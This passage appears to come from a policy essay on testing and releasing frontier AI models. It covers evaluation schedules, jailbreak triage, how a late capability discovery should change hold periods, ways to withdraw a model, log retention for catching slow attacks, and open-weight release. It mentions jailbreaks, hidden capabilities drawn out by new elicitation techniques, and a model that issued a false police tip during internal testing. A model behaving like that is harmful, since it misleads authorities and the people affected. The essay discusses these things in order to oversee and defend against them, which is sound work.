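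Developers already promise some of this. Nine of the twelve published safety policies that METR compared in December 2025 set out when or how often to run evaluations, typically during training, before deployment and after deployment. Anthropic has since replaced its policy. The new one, adopted in February 2026, commits it to regular Risk Reports covering all its models, and to publishing an update when it releases a significantly more capable model. Regular reports are a useful backstop, but a developer could publish one on time without having tested its models with the best technique from the previous month.

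Both leading US developers have more definite procedures for jailbreaks. OpenAI reproduces each new one, ranks it by severity, fixes it and adds it to its ongoing tests. Anthropic invites outside researchers to submit jailbreaks and is setting up a team to monitor reports around the clock. These procedures protect against failures in the safeguards but do less about dangerous abilities in fields that no safeguard covers. If Fable turned out to be unexpectedly good at something outside cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, its classifiers would not be designed to detect it, so developers also need to keep testing the model without its safeguards.

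### What a late finding means for the next hold

Suppose a developer thinks two exponential discovery curves are equally likely, one with a median of 30 days and the other with a median of 120 days. A retest then finds a dangerous capability on day 200. A discovery on that day is eight times as likely under the slower curve, so the odds, which were even, become 8 to 1 in favor of that curve.

Whether to hold the next model longer depends on the stakes. In the earlier trade-off between delay and early discovery, moving from the faster curve to the slower one lengthened the best hold if an early discovery was worth 10,000 days of delay, but shortened it if the discovery was worth only 1,000. In the second case, the developer should put its effort into better tests, slower stages and closer monitoring.

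The length of the next hold should also depend on why testers found the capability late. If the technique that revealed it did not exist earlier, testers can use it from the first day of the next hold, which need not last 200 days for that reason. The finding is still evidence that new techniques can reveal capabilities that earlier testing missed, so the developer should expect more of them. If the technique was available all along and nobody tried it, the testing was at fault, and the same team might miss the next capability even with more days.

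A late finding should also raise the developer's estimate of how often models have dangerous capabilities. But the developer has to count the retests that found nothing too, because otherwise the estimate would only rise and holds would keep getting longer.

A technique that draws out a hidden skill in one model may well work on models already in use, including those of other companies, so the developer should tell those companies, privately if the details are dangerous.

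### Withdrawing a model

Switching a model off for everyone is the most drastic option. A developer can first add a classifier for the specific problem, send all questions on the topic to a weaker model, or limit access to users whose identity it has checked. Anthropic used all of these measures for Fable and Mythos, along with the complete shutdown.

To choose among them quickly, people need to agree on how bad a given jailbreak is. After the Fable shutdown, Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It has four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily someone could come across it. According to Anthropic, the Amazon technique would have scored low on at least the first. The scale is sensible, but the companies drafting it sell the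 models it would be applied to, so someone else should do the scoring when the stakes are high.

The government's order covered foreign nationals, but Anthropic shut off Fable for Americans too because it could not tell the two groups apart. A developer that wants to withdraw a model from some users has to know beforehand who they are, and has to be able to cut access through every company that resells the model. Anthropic restored Fable on its own services first and had to restore it separately on the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

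Withdrawing a model stops future use, but the developer needs logs to find out what people have already done with it. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. Thirty days would be too short for some of the company's past surprises, such as the false police tip it noticed after 72 days, although that case came from internal testing rather than a customer. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* reports that business customers objected to keeping data even that long, and that Anthropic then introduced a system meant to give them the same privacy as storing nothing. A developer using any such system has to show that it can still catch a slow attack, because the 3/n rule covers only what monitoring would notice.

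### Open weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't withdraw the model later, so open weights need the longest hold. The developer can still retest the model and warn defenders about what it finds, but it can't add a new classifier to copies running on other people's computers.

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can still offer the model as a service for several months and retest it as new techniques appear. The weights need strict security in the meantime. In 2022, Stability AI tried this order with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version opened, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*.

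An uneventful stage as a hosted service is also weaker evidence than it seems that the weights are safe to publish, because users only had access to the model with its safeguards on. Anyone who downloads the weights can remove those safeguards and train the model further. At least one group in the hosted stage therefore needs access to the model without safeguards, permission to retrain it, and enough computing power to make a serious attempt. If that group fails to elicit dangerous capabilities, its failure supports publishing the weights much more than ten million ordinary conversations with the safeguarded model do.
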